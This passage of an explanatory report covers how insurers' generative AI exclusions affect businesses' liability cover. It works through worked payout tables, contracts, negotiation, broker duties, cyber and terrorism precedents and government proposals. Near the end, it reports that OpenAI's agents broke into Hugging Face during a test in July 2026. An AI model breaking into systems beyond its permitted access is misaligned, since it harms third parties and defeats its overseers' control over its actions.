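RAND concluded that silent wording leaves cover possible but makes a dispute more likely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) similarly describes silent cover as a legal battle "waiting to happen". The risk depends on the claim and the policy. The restaurant whose chatbot gave a false answer about peanuts has a strong argument for cover under a silent CGL policy, but a lender with a failing credit model has a weak one under a silent cyber policy.

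A business whose policy doesn't mention AI has to decide whether to ask the insurer to confirm that it covers AI. Confirmation written into the policy would remove the doubt, but asking might prompt the insurer to add an exclusion at renewal or offer an endorsement that covers only a short list of AI losses. A firm that sells AI-written advice probably needs an answer before a client sues. The restaurant may do better to leave the wording alone, as long as it answers any questions from the insurer truthfully.

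### Where does the business use AI?

The first step is to list every AI tool the business uses, including small ones, as the insurance broker OneDigital recommends in *Your Business Uses AI. Does Your Insurance Know That?* The list should include AI features in suppliers' software, because ISO's exclusions don't specify whose AI counts. Fenwick points out that companies outside the technology industry are also exposed, for example when employees use a chatbot to summarise contracts or analyse customer data.

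Gallagher advises builders to distinguish between AI that supports a decision, AI that makes one and AI that replaces technical work. An estimating tool that suggests how much steel to buy supports a decision, and an AI agent that places the order makes one. A tool that calculates the size of a beam replaces part of an engineer's technical work.

For each tool, the business should also note who supplies it, whether it can generate content, who checks its output and what harm a mistake could cause. The type of harm shows which policy to read. A wrong beam size could injure someone, so the CGL and umbrella policies matter most, while a wrong market forecast would cost a client money and lead to an E&O claim.

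RAND's data give some idea of which harms to consider first. Of the 249 generative AI lawsuits RAND examined, 150 concerned intellectual property or the way developers trained their models. Most businesses that only use AI don't face those risks. But 599 of the 713 public incidents involved misinformation or deepfakes, so any business that pays invoices should check whether its policies cover fraud. The incident data probably exaggerate the share of deepfakes, because a fake video of a celebrity attracts more attention than a contractor's wrong estimate.

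The list also helps when an insurer asks about AI on an application form. An inaccurate answer to an important question can give the insurer grounds to cancel the policy or refuse a claim.

### Which endorsements are attached?

A commercial policy normally lists its forms and endorsements by number in a schedule. ISO's generative AI exclusions are numbered CG 40 47 and CG 40 48 in a CGL policy, and CG 35 08 in a separate products and completed operations policy.

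OneDigital suggests searching the policy for "Artificial Intelligence" and "Generative AI", but those searches would miss some insurers' own exclusions. Jeziorski reports exclusions for "autonomous decision-making systems", "generative outputs" and "algorithmic processes", and none of those phrases contains either term.

An insurer can also reduce AI cover without adding an exclusion. Fenwick warns that the change may be in a definition or in a new edition of the main form. For instance, an E&O policy might redefine "professional services" as work performed by a person, which could leave out a report an AI agent wrote by itself. The business or its broker therefore needs to compare the whole policy with the previous year's.

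The best time to check for a generative AI exclusion is when the renewal quote arrives. Ropes & Gray points out that an insurer that already has approval for an exclusion can add it at renewal with little warning, leaving the customer little time to find replacement coverage. Old occurrence policies are also worth keeping, since they may still cover later lawsuits.

### Does the umbrella policy match the policy beneath it?

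A business should check its umbrella policy as well as its CGL policy, since either can exclude AI-related claims. Suppose a customer follows a shop's AI-written instructions, suffers a serious injury and wins $4 million. The shop has a $1 million CGL policy, a $5 million umbrella policy and a $2 million AI policy that covers bodily injury.

| Which liability policies exclude AI? | CGL pays | Umbrella pays | AI policy pays | Shop owes | Shop would owe without the AI policy |
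|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $1 million | $3 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| CGL only | Nothing | $3 million | $1 million | Nothing | $1 million |
| Umbrella only | $1 million | Nothing | $2 million | $1 million | $3 million |
| Both | Nothing | Nothing | $2 million | $2 million | $4 million |

Without exclusions, the two liability policies pay the whole claim. If both exclude AI, $2 million is uninsured, even though the shop bought an AI policy. The table assumes that the AI policy pays only what the others don't, and that the umbrella pays everything above the first $1 million, whoever pays that first million. An umbrella insurer might refuse to pay on those terms, so the shop should ask in advance.

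Legal fees could add to the shortfall. Unlike a standard CGL policy, an AI policy may deduct them from its limit. If the defence cost $300,000, only $1.7 million would be left for the customer, and the shop would owe $2.3 million.

For this claim, an exclusion in the umbrella costs more than one in the CGL policy. But most claims are far smaller than $4 million, and the umbrella would not have paid for a $200,000 injury even without an exclusion. A small firm that can get only one exclusion removed would probably benefit more often from removing the one in its CGL policy.

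### How do the E&O, D&O and cyber policies fit together?

For each tool on its list, the business can imagine a lawsuit and work out which policy would pay, though more than one may apply. Fenwick notes that if an employee uploads a client's confidential records to a chatbot, the claim could fall under cyber, privacy or professional liability insurance. Jones Day says that if an AI failure at a logistics platform interrupts a company's supplies, cyber or property insurance might cover the lost income.

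Having several relevant policies doesn't guarantee that any will pay. Shumaker warns that an insurer may exclude an AI loss, cap it, attach special conditions or cover it only under a separate endorsement. In IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, the lawyer Thomas Bentz asks whether an injury caused by an AI program belongs under general liability or cyber insurance. Cyber policies commonly exclude bodily injury, so a business with CG 40 47 on its CGL policy could have no coverage under either.

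The definition of AI in a broad exclusion needs particular attention. Policyholder Pulse observes that such an exclusion could apply to kinds of machine assistance that companies used for years before generative AI. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance gives the example of AI-based security software that fails to detect an attack. If a company's cyber policy had a broad AI exclusion, the insurer might refuse to pay because of a tool the company bought to reduce its risk.

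The business should also look for clauses that expressly cover AI. In March 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added one for AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes, according to Hinton. The clause would help a company that paid a fake invoice after a call from a cloned voice, but it doesn't cover faulty AI answers in general.

### Do any contracts require standard cover?

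Many contracts require a business to carry liability insurance, and an AI exclusion could put the business in breach, often without anyone noticing until after a loss. Gallagher reports that most construction contracts don't mention AI or AI exclusions, and that many owners and public agencies still assume a standard ISO policy broadly covers injury and property damage.

Whether a generative AI exclusion puts a contractor in breach of contract depends on the contract's wording. If a city requires "CGL insurance of $1 million", a policy with the exclusion CG 40 47 probably complies, although the city has less protection than it expected. If the contract requires cover "at least as broad as CG 00 01", the contractor is probably in breach, because the endorsement removes cover that the standard form provides. The city could then sue the contractor for what the missing insurance would have paid.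 The contractor may have sent the city a certificate of insurance that showed the $1 million limit but not the exclusion.

Project owners often require a contractor to add them to its policy so that the insurer covers them too. An AI exclusion in that policy then reduces the owner's cover as well as the contractor's. The same problem arises when a main contractor relies on its subcontractors' insurance. If a subcontractor's AI-assisted drawing causes a collapse and the subcontractor's policy excludes AI, the main contractor may have to rely on its own insurance or pay the claim itself.

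Gallagher recommends reviewing both kinds of contract and considering whether subcontracts should address AI exclusions directly. For example, a main contractor could ban CG 40 47 in its subcontractors' policies, but small subcontractors might be unable to comply. A business also needs to check its contracts with AI suppliers for the liability caps and limited indemnities that *Gallagher Re* describes.

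### What can a business negotiate?

Insurance policies, including their AI exclusions, are often negotiable, according to Haynes Boone's *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, advises policyholders to negotiate limits on these exclusions at renewal. Both firms have an interest in recommending negotiation, but asking takes little effort.

The table shows how some possible changes to CG 40 47 would affect three claims, assuming the CGL policy would otherwise cover them.

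| Change | Chatbot's wrong allergy advice makes a diner ill | Employee passes on wrong AI instructions, and a leak ruins a customer's floor | AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Insurer removes the exclusion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Insurer uses CG 40 48 instead | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| Exclusion applies only to AI that the business supplies to others | Open to argument | Probably covered | Covered |
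| Exclusion has an exception for bodily injury | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |

For most restaurants, shops and builders, CG 40 48 is a good compromise because it restores cover for both injuries and property damage. It is also simple to request because ISO has already written it, whereas an admitted insurer may need a regulator's permission to use wording drafted for one customer.

Limiting the exclusion to AI that the business supplies would suit a roofing company that uses ChatGPT in its office. It might not help a restaurant with a chatbot on its website, because the insurer could argue that the restaurant supplies the chatbot to its customers. The clause should therefore define "supplies", perhaps as selling or licensing AI.

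In other policies, a business can ask the insurer to define AI more narrowly or to require a closer link between the AI and the claim before the exclusion applies. Maschke and colleagues suggest asking whether the definition includes predictive text. Changing "in any way involving" to "caused by" would protect the accountant who used a chatbot only to polish an email.

The insurer should put any agreed change in an endorsement. An underwriter's email saying that the exclusion doesn't apply to spelling correction is useful evidence, but CGL policies generally state that only an endorsement can change their terms.

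### What can a small firm realistically obtain?

A small firm will usually have less success negotiating policy wording than a large one. Haynes Boone writes that the result can depend on the customer's and broker's relationships with the underwriter, the customer's importance to the insurer and how aggressive the proposed change is. A manufacturer that pays $2 million a year in premiums can expect an underwriter to discuss individual words, but a florist probably can't and may be buying a standard package that the insurer sells to thousands of shops.

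The florist can still ask whether the exclusion is optional, whether CG 40 48 is available instead, and whether another insurer would offer a policy with neither exclusion. Changing insurers may be its strongest option while insurers are competing for customers. That may be less true of umbrella insurance, since PropertyCasualty360 described the liability insurance market in April as persistently hardening, meaning cover was becoming more expensive or harder to buy. If the insurer won't change the exclusion, the florist can look for an add-on that covers AI-related injuries.

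Fenwick suggests that a company could also use a captive insurer to pay when an AI exclusion blocks a claim under its other policies. This is rarely practical for a small firm.

A business can also make an accident less likely by supervising its use of AI better, though this doesn't restore the lost cover. Gallagher recommends approving specific tools and setting rules for human review.

### What do brokers risk if they miss an exclusion?

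A broker who overlooks an AI exclusion could lose the client and might face a negligence claim. In its introduction to the article by Maschke and colleagues, Big "I" told agents and brokers that it was "incumbent" on them to watch for these exclusions when quoting or renewing liability policies. The insurer Chubb (2026) told British brokers that clients would expect them to interpret new wordings and explain gaps across several policies. A client's lawyer could cite such statements as evidence of what a competent broker should do.

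No lawsuit against a broker over a missed AI exclusion is publicly known. In general, a broker who fails to get the cover a client requested can be liable for the loss, but states differ on whether a broker must also volunteer advice. A restaurant that asked for "the same cover as last year" and received a policy with CG 40 47 would have a fairly strong case. One that never asked about its cover and didn't read the renewal documents would have a weaker case in many states.

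The restaurant would normally also have to show that the broker's mistake caused its loss. If other insurers offered policies without the exclusion, the restaurant could argue that a careful broker would have found one. If every available policy excluded AI, the broker could reply that the restaurant would have been uninsured for this loss anyway.

A broker can reduce this risk by telling clients about the exclusion in writing and recording which alternatives they declined. Brokers should also check their own E&O insurance for AI exclusions. If a broker used an AI tool to compare two policies and the tool missed CG 40 47, such an exclusion could leave the broker without cover for the client's claim.

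## Will the exclusions slow the use of AI or lead to better insurance?

No business is publicly known to have given up AI because it couldn't get insurance for it. CSIS nevertheless expects the exclusions to slow the use of AI in the United States. Other researchers expect them to lead to better insurance, because a large cyber insurance market developed alongside similar exclusions.

### The argument that exclusions will slow AI

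CSIS claims that many businesses treat an activity they can't insure as if it were forbidden. Its main example is from 2012, when the US and its European allies cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require such insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell.

Insurers can make an activity safer by attaching conditions to the cover they sell. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape US building rules. Building owners comply partly because they can't get fire insurance otherwise. An AI exclusion sets no such conditions, so customers can't get cover by using AI more carefully. CSIS describes this as regulating by withdrawal.

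Fathom, a nonprofit that developed one of the paper's four policy proposals, paid for the research.

### Do businesses avoid what they can't insure?

The tanker example is less relevant to AI than it seems, because ports refused uninsured ships, while nobody checks a restaurant's insurance before its chatbot answers a question.

The nearest equivalent is a contract that requires liability insurance. A city might reject a builder whose policy carries CG 40 47. Giving up AI wouldn't solve the builder's problem, because the endorsement would still be on the policy. The builder would need to change its policy or its insurer.

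Businesses also accept many risks with little insurance. For example, they kept using computers even though insurance covers only a small share of cyber losses. In a public comment, FDD (2026), a think tank that supports federal reinsurance for cyber risks, cites a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. US cyber insurance claims came to only about $3 billion in 2023, or 3% to 5% of even that older estimate.

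An exclusion can still make some uses of AI not worth the risk. Suppose an AI design tool saves a roofing contractor $20,000 a year. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the tool contributes to a $1 million injury claim, and if it does, a 50% chance that CG 40 47 allows the insurer to refuse the claim. The exclusion then costs the contractor an average of $2,500 a year (0.5% × 50% × $1 million), so the tool is still worth using. If it saved only $2,000 a year, the contractor would be better off dropping it. A cautious owner might drop it in either case, since one refused claim could bankrupt the firm.

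The exclusions are most likely to slow the use of AI in trades where mistakes injure people and AI saves little money. A marketing agency that depends on AI would probably keep using it.

### Has AI use slowed?

CSIS names no company that dropped or delayed AI because it lacked insurance cover. The closest evidence is a survey cited in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, an industry report led by the AI insurer AIUC, with co-authors from other insurers, AI developers and universities. In that survey, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. The report links this to the strong demand for AI cover in the Geneva Association's survey.

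But companies can worry about errors even when they are insured. A company might hold back an AI agent that could delete its customer records even if an insurer would pay for the damage. The same problem affects a 2026 McKinsey survey, in which nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as the main barrier, according to TechInformed's *Aon flags AI governance gaps as insurance scrutiny rises*.

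Meanwhile, AI use has kept growing. TechInformed reports that 88% of respondents to another McKinsey survey regularly used some kind of AI in 2025, up from 78% a year earlier. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Both figures are from before the ISO exclusions took effect. The ServiceTitan survey is more relevant because insurers had filed many exclusions for the contractor market by the time Rosanes reported it. In that survey, more contractors reported a business effect from AI than in 2025.

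Even that doesn't show that exclusions have no effect. Many contractors may not have one in their policies, or may not have noticed it, in which case it couldn't deter them.

AIUC has tried to estimate what a slowdown could cost. It calculates that about $200 billion of US economic output over ten years depends on insurers doing their part. The calculation starts from an International Monetary Fund forecast that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4%. That forecast depends partly on a score for how well prepared the country is. AIUC lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.71 to represent a future with weak institutions and raised it to 0.79 for one with strong institutions. The two results differed by $205 billion.

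AIUC chose those scores itself and did not measure how much insurance affects them, so the estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown. The difference is also only about 0.5% of the GDP forecast for the tenth year.

### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Anaesthesia is one of the best examples of insurers reducing a risk. As *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes, US malpractice insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims records to find out what was harming patients. They used the results to develop safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15% to 25% less in premiums. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and equipment may explain part of the fall, but the claims project gave doctors specific advice and a financial reason to follow it.

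Workplace injury rates also fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after insurers' inspectors and engineers began working with factories. By then, workers' compensation insurance was mandatory, so an employer couldn't avoid a demanding insurer by going uninsured.

Cyber insurance, which is mostly voluntary, has a poorer record. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, which found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding better security. Their requirements were shallow, and they may have helped finance further attacks by reimbursing ransom payments. In an earlier memo, FDD (2025) concluded that insurers had improved security only marginally. However, security chiefs found that insurers' questions helped them argue for bigger budgets, according to Agency Checklists, an insurance news site.

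CSIS first describes insurers as the only regulators of cybersecurity that kept pace with the technology, but later accepts that cyber insurance never matured as a private regulator, which fits the evidence better.

AI insurance currently resembles cyber insurance more than workers' compensation. Businesses don't have to buy it, and a chatbot whose supplier keeps changing the model is harder for an insurer to inspect than a restaurant's kitchen. Insurers can test AI systems, but a review that costs thousands of dollars makes little sense for a florist's $500 policy.

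CSIS is right that the standard exclusions set no safety conditions. CG 40 47 treats a restaurant that checks every chatbot answer the same as one that checks none. But silent cover usually sets no AI conditions either, so replacing it with an exclusion removes the payout after an accident without removing an incentive to be careful. The business may even become more careful, because it now pays for its own AI mistakes.

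### How could exclusions improve insurance?

An exclusion makes it clear to the insurer and the business that the policy won't pay for AI losses, which gives the business a reason to buy separate cover. The separate policy has its own premium and claims records, so the insurer can learn what AI losses cost. It can then charge less to customers who use AI safely. An insurer whose policies don't mention AI may not record that AI contributed to a claim.

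*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls exclusions a healthy correction that can keep older types of insurance from becoming unprofitable, but warns that they leave customers unprotected unless insurers also sell explicit AI cover. Its lead author, Trout, works at AIUC, a specialist insurer, and has written elsewhere that exclusions create opportunities for such companies.

The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) are more optimistic. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because AI cover will grow as cyber insurance did. They also argue that courts should consider each kind of harm separately. For instance, insurers might find it easy to cover an injury from a chatbot's bad allergy advice, even if they never want to cover copyright claims against AI developers.

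The prediction depends on businesses buying the new cover. A restaurant that finds the CG 40 47 exclusion in its policy and decides to go without AI cover contributes neither premiums nor claims data to an AI insurance market.

### What happened with cyber insurance?

The first cyber policies appeared in the late 1990s, with narrow cover and very low limits. Over the next two decades, ISO introduced endorsements that removed cover for data losses from ordinary liability policies. Its 2014 exclusions apply to the disclosure of confidential information and the loss of electronic data. One version makes an exception for bodily injury caused by lost data, but none of the generative AI exclusions has any exceptions.

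Breaches at companies such as Target and Equifax between 2013 and 2017 gave insurers years of losses to study. By mid-2019, insurers had also suffered large losses under policies they never meant to cover cyber risks, according to Browne Jacobson's *Silent AI*. In July 2019, Lloyd's of London told its insurers to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses, a requirement phased in from January 2020, CSIS reports.

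Businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance by the time of the 2014 exclusions. The market later became large, though figures for its size conflict. Abraham and Sharkey give $16.6 billion for the US alone, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives $16 billion for the whole world.

Cyber insurance still pays for only 28% of an insured business's losses in an average breach, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Premiums also jumped after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. The report suggests insurers could have reduced the damage by requiring basic protections earlier, such as a second login step. Cyber exclusions did lead to more insurance, but this took about 20 years, and the exclusions did much less to make customers safer.

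Lyons expects AI insurance to follow the same pattern more quickly. Insurance Insider is less sure, because AI may be harder to separate from other risks. A cyber loss usually starts with a recognisable event, such as a break-in, but AI can contribute to almost any ordinary mistake.

Another reason for doubt, according to CSIS, is that a faulty AI model could affect thousands of businesses at once, while a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others. This overstates the difference, because FDD describes cyber losses as highly correlated and CSIS itself uses the CrowdStrike outage as a comparison. The bigger difference may be that AI changes faster. The length of task that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so old claims may be of little use in predicting next year's losses.

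### What happened after terrorism exclusions?

Terrorism insurance is better evidence that a lack of cover can stop business activity. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the collapse of this insurance after the September 11, 2001 attacks halted major construction projects and grounded commercial aircraft until the government stepped in.

Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government shares insurers' losses from a major terrorist attack without charging them a premium in advance, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *How CBO Analyzes Public-Private Risk Sharing in Insurance Markets*. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the relevant types of insurance, then 20% of its losses above that. Suppose an insurer with $500 million in premiums faces $1.1 billion in claims. It pays the first $100 million and $200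 million of the rest, and the government pays the remaining $800 million. The programme covers total losses up to $100 billion.

In 2005 the US Treasury expected private insurers to fill most of the gap if the programme ended, and warned that extending it could hold back the private market, according to Insurance Journal's *Bush Administration Policy Questions Need for Renewal of Federal Backstop* (2005). The programme is still in force, so that prediction remains untested.

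| | Cyber | Terrorism | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How exclusions arrived | Gradually, over about two decades | Suddenly, after September 2001 | As optional forms, from 2025 and 2026 |
| Separate cover at the time | Available since the late 1990s | Little | Available, but with low limits and little clear cover for injuries |
| Major losses beforehand | Some | About $150 billion in the US, in 2026 dollars | Few |
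| What followed | A large but incomplete private market | A federal backstop | Too early to tell |
| Did insurers reduce the risk? | Slightly | Mostly a job for governments | Not yet known |

The AI exclusions are more like the cyber ones, because insurers are adding them gradually and some separate cover already exists. A sudden withdrawal after an AI disaster would be more like 2001. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that, in the worst case, a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, partly because insurers might abruptly stop covering AI.

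### Who pays for an uninsured loss?

The business that used the AI usually has to pay first. Insurance Insider reports that early court rulings have tended to hold the businesses that deploy AI responsible, not its developers. The business can try to recover the money from its AI supplier, but suppliers' contracts often cap the amount at a year's fees.

Suppose an error by a contractor's AI tool causes a roof to collapse, and an injured worker wins $1 million from the contractor. The contractor paid $3,000 for the tool that year. The table assumes that the supplier pays up to its cap and that the worker doesn't sue the supplier directly.

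| Situation | Insurer pays | Contractor pays | AI supplier pays | Worker goes without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $1 million | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI exclusion, contractor has $10 million in assets | Nothing | $997,000 | $3,000 | Nothing |
| AI exclusion, contractor has $300,000 in assets | Nothing | $300,000 | $3,000 | $697,000 |

In the last case, the worker bears most of the loss despite winning the lawsuit. The exclusion also gives the small contractor less reason to be careful than it gives the large one, because a company can't lose more than it has.

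The supplier's cap normally binds only its customer, so the worker could sue the supplier directly. But the worker would have to show that the supplier was legally at fault, which may be difficult if the contractor ignored the supplier's warnings or used the tool for the wrong job.

Some victims have no relationship with anyone involved. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, no contract between the two companies required OpenAI to pay. Hugging Face asked for a full record of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its account.

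Governments could respond by making insurance compulsory. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends mandatory cover for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms, under which victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Compulsory cover could protect the injured worker, but only if insurers would sell it at a price the contractor could afford.

Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if the extra safety is worth less than the extra cost of insuring them. Strict liability would also not help a worker whose employer or contractor had neither insurance nor the money to pay a claim.

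### Four proposals for governments

CSIS proposes an AI incident database, a working group of regulators, a federal backstop for catastrophic losses, and licensed organisations to verify AI systems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would run the database, which would be modelled on a US system for pilots to report near misses. Companies could report ordinary AI failures anonymously, with some legal protection, while a new law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers make good regulators, also want mandatory data collection.

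The main objection to the incident database is that its reports may not help insurers set prices unless insurers also know how many businesses use AI. Some AI failures also look like correct answers, so nobody reports them. The database would be more useful if it also recorded how much companies use each kind of system. It is still the most convincing of the four proposals because it is fairly cheap and could show which AI losses are common.

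The working group would include state insurance commissioners, through the NAIC, and several federal agencies. It would recommend how broad exclusions should be, identify which AI losses businesses can't insure, and set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. CSIS wants it to start soon because Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that it was also considering exclusions for AI agents.

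A deadline could prompt insurers to exclude AI from policies that now cover it silently. CSIS accepts that some would, as happened with cyber, but expects new products to fill the gaps. The risk is considerable, since RAND found that most insurers' policies don't mention AI. A restaurant with a strong argument for silent cover could lose it years before affordable replacement cover appeared. Regulators could produce the map of uninsured losses first, since it doesn't carry this risk.

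CSIS also supports the deadline with a poor example, Meta's court loss against its insurers. CSIS uses the case to show what happens when someone tests silent cover in court, but the ruling depended on whether Meta's alleged conduct was accidental, not on whether the policies mentioned AI.

The proposed backstop would apply to a failure that causes losses at thousands of businesses at once. It would follow the US system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance pays first, then the industry, and the government covers only what remains. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a version with a private layer of about $500 million and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. If the fund held $20 billion, a $30 billion disaster would cost the government about $9.5 billion.

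Critics worry that government support makes insurers and their customers less careful. Manns (2003), in *Insuring Against Terror?*, described federal programmes such as flood insurance as rife with this problem. Making the AI industry pay for losses before the government does would reduce it. CSIS claims that a government backstop for AI would cost nothing if no disaster occurred, but the promise of support could encourage risky behaviour long before any disaster.

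It is also too early to know how large the backstop should be, so CSIS wants Congress to wait for incident data. A cheaper first step would be to adapt the terrorism programme's yearly data collection, in which insurers estimate their losses from imagined attacks. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* recommends this. A backstop would do little for the injured worker, because one roof collapse is not a large enough catastrophe.

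Fathom developed the fourth proposal, under which states or the federal government would license independent organisations to check AI systems against safety standards. Insurers could use the results to decide whom to cover. Connecticut's governor signed a law in June 2026 that allows the state to license up to five such organisations in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would require large AI developers to hire one.

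Gabriel Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling risky investments could shop around for a favourable credit rating in the same way. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio measures bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Those rules remove some conflicts of interest, but a strict verifier could still lose customers to a lenient one. Verifiers would have less reason to be lenient if the insurer chose them, because the insurer pays when they miss a problem.

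Some versions could also leave injured people worse off. Ohio's bill would presume that a verified system's developer is not liable for the kinds of harm that the verifier checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, a serious misstatement to the verifier or concealment of a major risk. Someone injured by a developer's ordinary mistake might recover nothing from the developer. AI would then be easier to insure partly because victims would bear the cost.

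### What have regulators done?

State regulators approved most of the exclusions they reviewed, and neither they nor the NAIC appears to have taken new action on them between September and early December 2026. The working group that CSIS proposed does not appear to exist.

The NAIC has been working on a different question, how insurers themselves use AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) reported in August that regulators were making AI governance part of their examinations of insurers. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reports that the association is also expanding a pilot programme for evaluating insurers' AI. This work could help a customer whose insurer uses a biased model to set prices, but not a restaurant whose policy excludes claims arising from its chatbot.

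### China's support for AI insurance

China is encouraging AI insurance. In March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priority industries. The guidelines call for reserves to support specialised insurance and name three pilot regions, including the Yangtze River Delta. The state-controlled insurer PICC already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed intellectual property, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation.

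CSIS contrasts this with the US and concludes that Chinese firms don't face the same shortage of cover. It reports that technology insurance premiums in China grew about 44% in 2025, compared with about 7.4% for insurance overall. But that growth came before the guidelines and covers all technology insurance, not just AI.

PICC's product doesn't appear to cover injuries or property damage, the losses that CG 40 47 removes from Coverage A. CSIS doesn't examine whether ordinary Chinese liability policies cover AI. The guidelines show that the government wants more AI insurance, but they don't show that Chinese businesses are better insured than American ones against mistakes made by their chatbots.
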